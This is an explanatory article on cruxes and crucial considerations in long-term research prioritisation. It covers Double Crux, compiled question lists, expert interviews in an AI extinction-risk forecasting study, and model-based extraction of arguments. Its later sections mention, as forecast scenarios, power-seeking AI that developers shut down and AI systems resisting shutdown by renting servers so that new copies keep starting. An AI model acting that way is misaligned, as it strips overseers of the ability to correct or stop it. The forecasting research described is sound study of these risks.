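# Collecting, rating and mapping the crux beliefs behind long-term research priorities

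## What a crux is, and why researchers would pool them

A belief is a crux for a person's conclusion if changing their mind about the belief would change their mind a lot about the conclusion. The word is used this way mainly in two overlapping online communities, one devoted to reasoning well and the other to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing good that help most. Some members of both work on macrostrategy, which is research into how present actions affect the long-term future and which large aims should come first. They disagree a good deal about those aims. One proposal for making use of this disagreement is for researchers to collect their cruxes in one place, word them so that others can test them, rate how much each one matters, and use the result to help decide what to study next.

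### The definition at work

*Crux*, a wiki entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the reasoning forum LessWrong, uses the example of believing that it is raining. A person's cruxes for this belief might include being outdoors and feeling a lot of water fall, not dreaming, and not being tricked by aliens. Someone who found out that the water came from a film crew's hose would stop believing it was raining. The dream and alien examples show that a crux can be a background assumption so obvious to its holder that it never comes up, since hardly anyone would give "I am not dreaming" as a reason for thinking that it is raining.

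A reason can also fail to be a crux. Suppose the same person heard a forecast of rain this morning. The forecast is a good reason to believe it is raining, but someone who is already getting wet could learn that it was for another city and still believe it is raining. Premises also differ from cruxes, which belong to a person rather than an argument. If the forecast were the only premise in an argument for rain, refuting it would defeat the argument without changing the wet person's mind.

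The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a long-term example of someone who works on AI safety because they believe that transformative AI will arrive within a few decades. If they lost that belief, they would move to another problem. The arrival date is a crux for that person, but it would not be one for a colleague who thinks that the safety work will take a century and so should start now, whenever transformative AI arrives.

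The wiki's definition is also stricter than the one Bensinger and colleagues give on LessWrong. It requires the person to drop the view entirely, while theirs requires only that the person change their mind a lot. The looser definition works better for uncertain questions, because it counts a researcher's fall from 90% confidence to 55% even though the researcher still holds the view.

Some cruxes are combinations of beliefs. Eli Tyre reports in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that people often hold a conclusion they would keep if they gave up either of two beliefs, but would drop if they gave up both. Anyone who tests such beliefs one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

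### True rejections and crucial considerations

The reason people give when challenged may not be their crux, or even much of a reason. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Is that your true rejection?*, described listeners who dismissed his ideas about future technology because he had no PhD. By a true rejection he means whichever causes were decisive when the listener first said no, and he suspected that the cause here was a quick association with science fiction or doomsday cults. He thought that if he had a doctorate, they would have demanded tenure at a major university instead. His example is Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), whose critics wanted technical details or a PhD. Drexler spent six years supplying both, and Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics changed their minds. This is an anecdote from a sympathiser, but a collection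 that simply recorded stated reasons would probably fill up with entries like the missing PhD, on which nobody's conclusion depends.

The EA Forum wiki treats a true rejection as a crux for rejecting a view. The two can differ, because a true rejection is whatever caused someone to reject the view, while a crux is a belief that would change their mind if it changed now. Someone may reject an idea because it sounds odd and later find a solid argument against it. After that, the idea could stop sounding odd to them and they would still reject it.

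The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of the term "crucial consideration" in his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014). He imagines a hiker with a map and a compass who is working out the exact bearing and how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle might point anywhere and all the careful adjustment was worthless. A crucial consideration is an idea or argument that, once taken into account, similarly calls for a major change in what one aims at or works on. For utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, Bostrom defines it more narrowly as a consideration that radically changes the expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value weighted by its probability) of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

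In the hiker's case, "my compass points north" is the crux, and "the magnet has come loose" is the crucial consideration. The hiker had relied on the crux all along, and had to give it up on learning that the magnet was loose. The EA Forum wiki similarly describes a crucial consideration as a reason for rejecting a belief that is currently a crux for some cause. A crucial consideration also concerns large aims, whereas people can have cruxes about matters as small as rain or school uniforms.

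### A dispute over the word

In *If researchers shared their #1 idea daily, we'd navigate existential challenges*, Arel (2026) uses "crux" as short for "crucial consideration", meaning an idea that could put humanity on a markedly better course if people understood it and acted on it. The post, published on 14 January, launched a forum for such ideas. Arel has also used the word more broadly for any factor that determines a large part of how valuable the future will be. The classic example is preventing human extinction.

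Yarrow Bouchard objected the next day, in a comment under Arel's post, that "crux" is not short for anything. Bouchard quoted Merriam-Webster on the word's history. In Latin, a crux was a cross or stake used for torture. The word entered English in the early 18th century as a term for a puzzling problem, and in the late 19th it came to mean the point a court had to resolve before it could resolve the whole case. Bouchard added that the EA Forum's own wiki calls a crucial consideration a related concept, not a synonym. Bouchard is right that "crux" is not an abbreviation, but the dictionary also records a present-day meaning, any important part of a problem or argument, which is loose enough to cover Arel's usage.

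The better objection is practical, and a small example brings it out. A fund has to choose between two projects. Project A would lower the chance of human extinction. Project B would improve the institutions that a surviving civilisation inherits. Three beliefs are on the table:

- C1: institutions set up this century persist for many centuries.
- C2: the long future will hold very many people.
- C3: the risk of extinction this century is above 5%.

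The choice is a simplified version of a real dispute. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users argued over whether additional effort does more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive.

C1 favours B, because better institutions that collapse within two generations help only those two generations. C3 favours A, because a larger danger gives A more risk to remove and makes it less likely that anyone will survive to inherit B's institutions. C2, a populous future, makes survival more valuable, but it also makes good institutions more valuable if they last. A trustee who is sure of C1 may therefore find that C2 makes both projects more valuable without changing her choice, so it is not a crux for her. It may well be a crux for a trustee who doubts C1, because on that view only A helps later generations.

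In Arel's sense, C2 is a very important crux for everybody, since few things matter more to the total value of the future than how many people live in it. Conversely, whether project A's staff are competent could decide the trustee's vote but would be a very minor factor in how the future goes.

So a request to rate C2 from 0 to 10 is ambiguous. A trustee who takes it to mean "how far would my conclusion move?" writes 0, while one who takes it to mean "how much of the future's value depends on this?" writes 10, and their average of 5 measures neither. A collection has to settle on one meaning, and the first, personal one seems better because people can check it by asking themselves what they would do if they gave up the belief. Large claims about the world can still be included once someone says which of their own conclusions depends on them. But each rating then applies to one person and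 one conclusion, so ratings from different people can't simply be added up.

### From two people to many

The habit of asking for cruxes spread through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning at workshops. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, describes a technique in which two people who disagree look for a double crux, a belief that is a crux for both of them and on which they take opposite views. Suppose they are arguing about school uniforms, and both come to accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. The claim that uniforms prevent bullying is then their double crux. Sabien counts the conversation as a success at that point, before they look at any studies, because they now agree on what the answer depends on. The chapter concedes that the method had not yet been formally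 studied. Tyre, who has long experience of developing the method at CFAR, thinks the most important function of CFAR's class on it was to spread the concept of a crux.

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argued that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, and that one person's crux may matter little to the other. Tyre answers a version of this worry, in which someone's belief rests on a great many small considerations. If Alice and Bob disagree strongly, it would be a strange coincidence for fifty independent factors to point mostly one way for her and mostly the other way for him. More likely, some deeper belief generates most of the factors, and that belief is the crux. This reply is somewhat persuasive for strong disagreements between two people, but much less so for a single researcher who is 60% confident after weighing a dozen unrelated considerations and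 may have no crux to report.

Double crux is hard to extend beyond two people. Tyre calls "triple crux" infeasible and advises that two of the three people find their double crux first, after which one of them starts again with the third. For groups of more than about six, Tyre would use another method. One difficulty is that the same belief has to be a crux for every person added, and "opposite views" stops making sense once there are four positions. The other is the number of pairs. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six people form 15 pairs and twenty form 190. According to *Training regime day 9 double crux*, a LessWrong post, CFAR instructors said that they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took more than five hours. Even at one hour per pair, twenty researchers would need 190 hours. The true figure is lower because people who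 share a view can brief one another, but a researcher who joins the field next year will have heard none of these discussions.

In a written collection, a belief does not have to be a crux for two people at once. Each entry records one person's crux alongside that person's conclusion, and readers can later find where the cruxes overlap.

### Why macrostrategy might gain

Bostrom's talk contains most of the case for collecting cruxes, though that was not its subject. He describes "deliberation ladders", sequences of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in alternating directions. On his ladder about funding nanotechnology, the first step is that we should fund it for the sake of medicine and clean energy. But it could yield new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not. Someone will develop it anyway, though, so responsible people should develop it first. But they are already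 ahead, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. Yet serious preparation will start only once a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer, leaving more time to prepare, so we should push for one now. But it would be safer for superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond our own) to come first, since it could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove the dangers of superintelligence, so we should oppose the funding. But open opposition would alienate the scientists whose cooperation we need. Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the ladder ends there.

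Two careful people who stop at different steps in a chain of reasoning can give a funder opposite advice, even if neither made a mistake in the steps they took. If both write down where they stopped, each can at least see what the other has considered. Bostrom also describes crucial consideration components, which are arguments or data that settle nothing alone but might be decisive when combined with another piece. If different people know the two pieces, pooling is the obvious way to combine them.

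Macrostrategy researchers also lack feedback. Bostrom points out that billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and have learned a great deal from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering events millions of years ahead. A mistaken assumption in macrostrategy can go unnoticed for a whole career, without the visible failures that tend to expose mistakes in engineering. Criticism from colleagues is only a partial substitute, because they may share the mistake.

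An assumption also has to be visible before others can criticize it. Arel admits to thinking about cruxes constantly but often not writing them down, so they stay undeveloped and other people never see them. This is one person's account, but a shared collection could plausibly reduce the problem.

If each new consideration on a ladder can reverse the conclusion, a collection that reaches the fifth rung is not necessarily closer to the truth than one that stops at the fourth. Bostrom advised continuing to search for missing considerations, avoiding irrevocable steps in the meantime, and revising one's estimates by less than each striking new argument seems to warrant.

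### Credences and conditional forecasts

Rating cruxes requires a finer scale than "believes" and "does not believe". A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A conditional forecast is the probability they would give to one claim if another turned out true. It is written P(U|c), where U is the question they ultimately care about and c is an answer to the crux.

Say that Ana wonders whether her train will be late tomorrow (U). Her credence in snow overnight (c) is 10%. If it snows, she would put the chance of a late train at 65%, and if it does not, at 15%. Her credence in a late train should then be

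P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c) = 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.20.

If she had told a friend 40%, her numbers would contradict one another. The conditional forecasts also show how much the snow matters to her. When she looks out of the window in the morning, she will go from 20% up to 65% or down to 15%. If she had answered 20% in both cases, the snow would not be a crux. A crux doesn't have to cause the outcome, so a text message from a friend at the station would be just as good a crux.

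Building a shared map of cruxes starts with gathering candidate beliefs from researchers and their publications. An editor or the contributor then writes an entry for each belief, giving its wording, the conclusion it bears on and the reasons for it. Where possible, they also rewrite the belief as a question that stated criteria can settle at a stated date. Contributors rate how much each entry matters, and those who disagree work through the entries together and revise their credences if they find reason to. Someone links the entries, recording how the answer to one bears on another, and researchers and funders use the map to choose what to study. The whole process depends on people continuing to contribute after the first few weeks.

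## How cruxes are gathered from people and texts

Candidate beliefs can come from volunteers who post them, an editor who reads what the field has written, interviews, or texts produced for another purpose. These methods take very different amounts of time and money, and they yield different beliefs because they draw on different people answering different questions.

### Open posting

Crux, the forum that Arel launched in January 2026, leaves nearly all the work to contributors, who write short essays in their own words. Each may post one idea a day, in at most 1,111 words, so that a reader can finish any post in under five minutes. The limits are meant to make people choose their most important idea and spend their time sharpening 500 words instead of writing 3,000. Arel calls the comments "sub-cruxes" and reserves them for details, context and discussion. Contributors may also cross-post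 to the EA Forum and LessWrong.

Arel hopes that hundreds of researchers will post every day. Two hundred posts would take almost 17 hours to read at five minutes each, so somebody would have to sort them, and open posting would only delay the editing. By July 2026 the launch announcement had a score of only 11 on the EA Forum and one comment, in which Bouchard objected to the word "crux". This response is only a rough guide to how many people use the site.

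Open posting favours people who enjoy writing and already think about humanity's course, but the wording of the request probably matters more. If the request is for the idea that matters most to the future, the trustee choosing between projects A and B would probably post C2 (a populous future), even though her vote depends on C1 (lasting institutions). Nobody is likely to use their only post of the day on a background assumption that seems too obvious to mention.

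### Lists that an editor compiles

Michael Aird compiled *Crucial questions for longtermists* in 2020 for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk. Longtermists are people who think that improving the long-term future should be a leading moral priority. Their thinking about strategy was scattered across articles, blogs, books, podcasts and videos, often with different terms for similar things. Aird drew on this material and on earlier writing by Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson. He sorted the questions into topics, broke the broad ones down into narrower ones that feed into them, and linked the result to documents full of sources. Part of the branch on timing runs as follows, slightly reworded:

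- When is the best time for work and donations?
  - How will "leverage over the future" change over time?
    - How will our knowledge of what to do change?
    - How will the neglectedness of longtermist causes change?
    - Which windows of opportunity might open and close, and when?
    - Are we biased towards thinking that leverage is unusually high now?
      - How often have people been wrong about this in the past?
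  - How effectively can we "punt to the future"?
    - How fast would financial investments grow in the long term?
    - How often would someone expropriate them?
    - Would the people who inherit them act in ways we would endorse?

Punting here means leaving resources for later people to use. A donor deciding whether to give now or invest can follow the branch to the point where she and a colleague disagree. For example, they may agree about investment returns but disagree about whether their successors will share their aims.

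Aird looked for three kinds of questions: those on which longtermists hold different beliefs that play an explicit part in their strategies, those where some longtermists think learning more would change their strategy, and those that some longtermists seem not to have noticed. He left out anything on which practically all longtermists agree. This keeps the list to disagreements, but a belief that the whole group wrongly shares will be included only if the compiler notices the mistake. Aird also took longtermism as given and mostly set moral questions aside, so the list offers little to readers whose main disagreement is about population ethics or the moral status of animals.

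Aird describes these questions as ones that reveal a double crux behind different strategies. Two of the trustee's beliefs correspond to questions on the list, C2 to one about the possible scale of the human-influenced future and C3 to one about how high total existential risk is. But the list doesn't include anyone's answers, so it can't show on its own who disagrees about a question or whose choice would change with their answer, and both are needed to identify a double crux. Aird saw this gap and suggested that future work might collect people's actual beliefs and decisions systematically, for instance by surveying experts.

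### A hundred questions from a thousand

Conservation scientists have compiled similar lists with far more people. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes several such exercises, including one to find the hundred ecological questions that British policy makers most wanted answered. Thirty-nine people from government agencies, non-governmental organisations and universities canvassed their professional networks, and 654 people helped produce 1,003 candidate questions. The organisers sorted these into twelve themes and held a two-day workshop.

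On the first day, policy makers stuck gold stars (two points) on roughly the best tenth of the questions in each theme and silver stars (one point) on roughly the next tenth. Participants then discussed only the questions with at least one star, and by the evening 188 remained. The next day, three groups cut their shares of these to 33, 33 and 34 questions. Academics did not vote but were there to help with the wording and point out questions that research had already answered.

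A later exercise covered conservation worldwide. 761 people contributed to 2,291 questions, and the participants voted by spreadsheet before they met. The organiser asked each of them to keep about 5% of the questions in the themes they knew, but many kept more, and the vote removed only 28% of the list, leaving 1,655 questions with at least one vote. Small groups of specialists cut these to 258 in a single day. Further group work, a general discussion and a last vote reduced the list to 100.

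*One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity* lists the questions that a well-chosen group favoured after two days of discussion. Sutherland, Adams and colleagues present them as the questions whose answers would have the greatest impact on conservation practice and policy, which is a stronger claim than the procedure supports. The method is at least practical, since others have used it widely. *Grand challenges in entomology*, which reports a similar exercise for insect science, mentions a detailed review of 41 examples from ecology, biodiversity and environmental science.

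The organisers of these exercises also had criteria for a good question, which Aird's list lacks. A realistic research design should be able to answer the question, and its scope should be manageable for a single research team. The answer should be factual and should not depend on value judgements. "It all depends" should not be a possible answer. A question about an intervention should name the subject, the intervention and a measurable outcome. Much of Aird's list would fail these criteria. For example, he asks whether the experiences of digital beings would matter morally, which depends on a value judgement, and how "clueless" we are. The criteria suit a list of research projects better than a list of cruxes. A macrostrategy collection that adopted all of them would lose some real cruxes, since a funder's choice can easily depend on a moral belief.

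Voting also distorts the results. *The 50 Most Important Questions Relating to the Maintenance and Restoration*, a report on a similar exercise about linking up habitats in the European Alps, warns that the outcome depends on who takes part, how many people formulate the questions and how the voting works. It also warns that participants will tire as they read through a list of more than 400 questions, which puts the later ones at a disadvantage. It proposes giving each participant the questions in a different random order. Even so, one person working part-time was able to run the whole exercise, mostly by email.

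### Structured interviews

An interviewer can ask people directly what would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this on the debate about AI risk in *Conditional Trees*. They did the work at the Forecasting Research Institute from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches through possible events to a final outcome, and each event has a number showing how much more or less likely it makes what follows. The final outcome here was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction.

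The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Most of the experts had professional or academic experience of AI risk. The researchers found them through their funders and their own networks, then through further recommendations. They had planned to interview people who expected advanced AI soon and people who expected it late, with both worried and unworried people in each group. But 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in an earlier tournament run by the same institute had said 3%. The researchers added the superforecasters to include some low estimates.

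Each interview lasted about an hour. After briefly explaining conditional trees, the interviewer asked for the person's probability of extinction by 2100 and usually for the main forces behind it. The interviewee then brainstormed events that could happen by a first date, typically 2030, and that would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best event or combined several, added detail, and gave the probability of extinction if that event happened. They repeated the process for later dates, by default 2050 and 2070, while the interviewer drew the growing tree on a shared screen. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

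A separate team later drafted 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria, so the experts did not have to. Some meaning was lost in the process.

The next step was to find out how informative each of the 75 questions was, meaning how far learning its answer could be expected to move a forecaster's credence in extinction. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. Most of the questions that went on to the main survey had scored well either in this quick round or with five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views and stood in for them. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about twenty minutes on each question. They rated 13 of the 75, along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

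Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Scores are percentages of the most that a forecaster could learn, so 100% would mean that the answer settled the ultimate question. The highest score was 6.34%, so even the best question would leave these forecasters almost as uncertain about extinction as before. That question was about a scenario in which AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the danger. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

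### How far to trust the ninefold result

The comparison favours the interviews in two ways. First, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, platform users choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves, and nobody had selected the platform questions for informativeness. Second, the interview questions had been filtered, and most of the 13 had already scored well with the same superforecasters or with the stand-ins, while the platform questions had only been popular. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the filter's ranking. These averaged 0.14%, against 0.12% for the ten platform questions. Two questions can't settle much, but they suggest that an hour with an expert yields plenty of uninformative questions and that a good part of the benefit comes from filtering them. The filter was also unreliable, since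 it had dropped the question that eventually scored highest, which the researchers later put back.

Single respondents also had a large influence on the averages. The runner-up, at 3.55%, was a scenario in which AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, the internet, housing or work. One superforecaster gave this event a probability of only 0.5%, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of that person's total probability of extinction (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, out of 0.001), and the question scored 25% for them. Without this respondent, the average falls to about 0.5%, which is still higher than any platform question. McCaslin and colleagues keep such outliers because one person in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That seems reasonable for a collection of cruxes,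 where a belief that matters enormously to a few people is worth recording, but it makes the ranking fragile.

The choice of judges mattered even more. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average. Eleven worried experts, who averaged 16.8%, also rated some of the questions, and they disagreed sharply with the superforecasters about which were informative:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
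|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned general AI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (from a platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Only four to six experts answered each question, so the individual figures are weak evidence. Still, the popular platform question in the last row, which the superforecasters found nearly worthless, came third among the 13 questions that the experts rated. Only the superforecasters judged the full set of platform questions, so the headline ninefold advantage applies to sceptics about AI risk. Nobody knows how large it would be for the people whose interviews produced most of the questions.

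A better-supported benefit is that the interviews brought up subjects that forecasting platforms neglected. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions and 7% of those on the platform questions. A member of the team also compared 31 of the experts' prompts about alignment (whether AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) with the questions already on the platforms, and found that those questions wholly or mostly covered only two of the prompts.

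The forecasts alone do not show why the experts made them, though. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum summary of the study, Will Aldred asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. A warning shot is an early, visible failure that could frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously. The experts may have considered this effect and expected little from it, or they may never have thought of it. A later reader cannot tell which if a collection stores only their conditional forecasts.

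### What went wrong in the interviews

McCaslin and colleagues report several difficulties with their interviews. An hour was too short for everything they had planned, and they soon dropped an exercise in which interviewees ranked other people's events. The default dates did not suit interviewees who expected transformative AI within a few years, so some early interviews produced less useful material. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, which made their answers hard or impossible to turn into questions. The interviewers also regretted asking only how much each event would matter and not how likely it was.

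Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events when more ordinary, likelier ones might have been more informative. The researchers suspect they encouraged this by asking what would raise someone's probability "a lot". The 10% floor was meant to prevent it, but people may have taken 10% as a target, and events that seem 10% likely to a worried expert can seem much less likely to others. The superforecasters gave the top-scoring scenario a 6% chance. When drafting the final questions, the team sometimes removed conditions to make an event more probable.

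The biggest problem was the labour involved. At twenty minutes a question, each forecaster would have needed 25 hours to rate all 75, so the researchers needed the one-minute filter. Experts gladly spent an hour inventing questions but were much less willing to rate them. The stand-ins who replaced them in the filtering round did badly, and their ratings of the 2030 questions tended strongly in the opposite direction from the experts' later ratings. The superforecasters also found conditional forecasting hard, and their first answers often contradicted one another. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, and perhaps using language models or paid crowds for some of the drafting and filtering.

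### Extraction from existing texts

Collecting cruxes from texts takes no time from the people who hold them. The quickest example is The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer*, a searchable table of about 39 posts from the EA Forum and LessWrong. The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, wanted open questions that matter to decisions and that academic work might answer. It used AI to help find posts whose authors state a crux outright, say what would change their minds or name a question that is holding up their research. The work took one to two hours, or about two or three minutes a post.

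Each row gives the post, its author and date, the belief the author's conclusion depends on or the finding that would change the author's view, and how explicitly the author stated it. The Unjournal adds why the entry matters, how relevant it is to its own work and, where possible, a candidate research question. People add new entries by hand, and readers can suggest posts or annotate existing rows. The organisation describes the coverage as patchy and tilted towards AI safety, AI welfare and the choice between causes, and expects some entries will need correcting. Searching for explicit statements creates a deeper bias. Authors who write "my crux is" mostly belong to the communities that popularised the word, so the search will miss an equally thoughtful economist who never uses such phrases.

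In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tackle that problem by reconstructing what speakers leave unsaid. Their September 2026 revision covers the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, technologists and public figures. They split each transcript by guest and had language models summarise what the guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. Each premise was classified as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

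For 76% of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise that the speaker had left out. To do this, they had to assume that the speaker was reasoning coherently, so some of these premises may be the models' guesses at what a sensible person would have to think rather than the speaker's own beliefs. Value judgements were the most likely to go unstated, at 42.5%, while forecasts almost never did. This fits the suspicion that a collection of stated reasons will miss whatever its contributors take for granted. Two human coders checked the extracted reasoning for a sample of thirty speakers.

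Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, including many people who had never met. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs. The researchers used the models to look for the premises on which the two sides clashed and to separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. One of their root disagreements is whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements depend on it.

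Across all the pairs, claims about causes made up 40.1% of root disagreements, compared with the 28.6% expected from how common such premises were. Forecasts made up 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%, and present facts made up 19.0%, compared with an expected 38.6%. In a smaller set of conclusions about AI and human relationships, value judgements and definitions seemed to matter more, but the differences were not statistically significant. Debates about existential risk therefore seem to contain plenty of cruxes that evidence could eventually bear on.

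A root disagreement resembles a double crux, but it is a difference between two arguments and may not be a crux for either speaker. LeCun supports his conclusion with three parallel lines of argument. If he gave up his belief in gradual progress, he might keep his conclusion because of another line, as with the combined cruxes that Tyre describes. An interviewer could ask LeCun what he would conclude then, but a model given a transcript can only predict his answer. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning that led to their opinion.

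### People nobody asks, and reasons that are not cruxes

Most of these collections begin with people already in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute found its experts through its funders and networks, Aird wrote for people who accept longtermism, and The Unjournal searched two forums. People who looked into existential risk, decided that the case for working on it was weak and took other jobs would rarely appear in these collections. Their cruxes could be especially valuable because they bear on whether the field should be doing this work at all. The podcast study does better because critics such as LeCun did not have to agree to take part, but it covers only people whom one host chose to invite.

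The conservation exercises reached more people by having every participant canvass others. In the British one, 39 participants brought in 654 contributors, or about 17 each. Interviewers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked interviewees at the end to name people they disagreed with but respected. The interviewers thought the answers could have led them to new interviewees, but did not remember this ever happening.

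Even the right people may name the wrong beliefs. Drexler's critics, for example, asked for him to have a PhD. Conditional forecasts can expose some false cruxes like this one, if a critic gives Drexler's claims the same probability with and without the PhD. But a critic could also sincerely forecast a large change in their view and then not change their mind after he earned the degree.

People may also change their minds for reasons they never listed. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study raised their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, though none of the questions was due to resolve for years. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or thinking through combinations of scenarios, may have changed their minds. They propose asking the participants for new forecasts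 once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether these shift as much as the participants had predicted. Researchers could learn within a year or two how well people know their own cruxes by running the same study in a field whose questions resolve sooner.

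## Writing a crux so that others can test and revise it

Most cruxes start as a passing remark, such as "it depends on whether institutions last". The speaker knows roughly what they meant, but a colleague can't tell what would show it to be wrong, and the speaker may have forgotten the meaning by the time any evidence arrives. A written entry records a definite meaning, though it usually loses part of the original belief.

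### From a remark to an entry

The trustee choosing between project A (less risk of extinction) and project B (better institutions) starts from C1. A bad version of C1 would be "institutions last". Some institutions last and some don't, so no finding could count against that claim.

A better version is "at least a third of the public institutions founded this century will still exist in 2300". Two trustees can now give different probabilities for the same claim. But neither will live to see the answer. The word "exist" is also too loose, because a court can keep its name and building long after it stops deciding cases independently.

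A good version replaces "exist" with "carry out their main function" and adds a question that someone can answer soon:

> By 31 December 2028, will two historians working separately find that at least 30% of 200 public institutions founded between 1700 and 1800 still carry out their original main function?

The fund should draw the 200 at random from records made at the time, since a modern list would consist mostly of survivors. It should also say in advance who decides if the historians disagree, and what happens if they never report. One of the platform questions that McCaslin and colleagues tested, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, depends on an exam that may never take place. Its writers therefore allowed for the answer "ambiguous".

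The full entry might look like this:

| Part | The trustee's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least a third of the public institutions founded this century will still carry out their main function in 2300 |
| Conclusion it bears on | The fund should choose B over A |
| Direction | If true, it favours B |
| What would count as an answer, and by when | The historians' report, by 31 December 2028 (partial evidence only) |
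| Credences | 60% that the claim is true; 80% that B is the better choice if it is, 20% if it isn't |
| Reasons | Several universities have outlasted the states that founded them; on the other side, reforms often fade within a generation |
| Author and date | A trustee of the fund, 1 October 2026, version 1 |

The direction needs stating because a colleague might count the same claim against B, thinking that lasting institutions mostly preserve their founders' mistakes. Her credences imply 56% confidence in B (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20).

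She should also say how far the historians' report would move her. Suppose she gives a "yes" a 60% chance. Her credence in the claim would rise to 70% after a "yes" and fall to 45% after a "no". If the report affects her vote only through the claim, then

P(B is better | yes) = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

P(B is better | no) = 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.47.

Learning for certain whether the claim is true would move her to 80% or 20%. The report can move her only to 62% or 47%, because eighteenth-century institutions are an imperfect guide to modern ones. She accepts this much smaller shift to get an answer by 2028.

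### What the precise question leaves out

Forecasters call this kind of rewriting operationalisation. For the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues gave each idea from the interviews to one main writer, who considered several wordings. The team compared the drafts on how much of the idea they kept, whether odd cases could produce a "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason, how practical they would be to settle and how much effort forecasters would need to put in.

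Some of the finished questions differ a lot from the original ideas. One expert's warning sign was the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The finished question is whether, by 2030, Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This is easy to settle, but the answer would be no if the system existed and Carlsmith was 85% confident of it.

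Another expert's sign was a lack of progress in public discussion and regulation of AI. The question based on it resolves "yes" if private investment in AI passes $500 billion and keeps growing, and if fewer than 70% of people in the median country think AI has mostly been bad for society. The question could resolve "yes" even if governments regulated AI strictly.

In one scenario, an expert specified that AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life and that society's response would be inadequate. The finished question left out society's response. Any of five outcomes would resolve it as "yes", such as AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It was still one of the study's highest-scoring questions, so a question can be informative without being faithful to the belief behind it.

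The team member who compared the experts' alignment ideas with existing platform questions scored how new each idea was, and then how new the finished question was, from 0 (already covered) to 1 (completely new). The averages were close, at 0.67 for 31 ideas and 0.71 for 29 questions, but the two scores matched for only about 40% of the questions. Some questions became more novel when the writers added detail, and about as many became less novel. These are the judgements of one person, who had also written some of the questions, but they suggest that turning an idea into a question often changed how new it was.

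Criteria can also look precise but be ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's other AI study brought worried experts and sceptics together to look for cruxes. One of its criteria was that AI systems could resist shutdown attempts outside a controlled environment. An AI system might meet this by renting servers from several companies, so that a new copy starts whenever someone turns one off. On a stricter reading, it would have to break into guarded data centres, which is far harder. Two forecasters who read the criterion differently could give very different probabilities even if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

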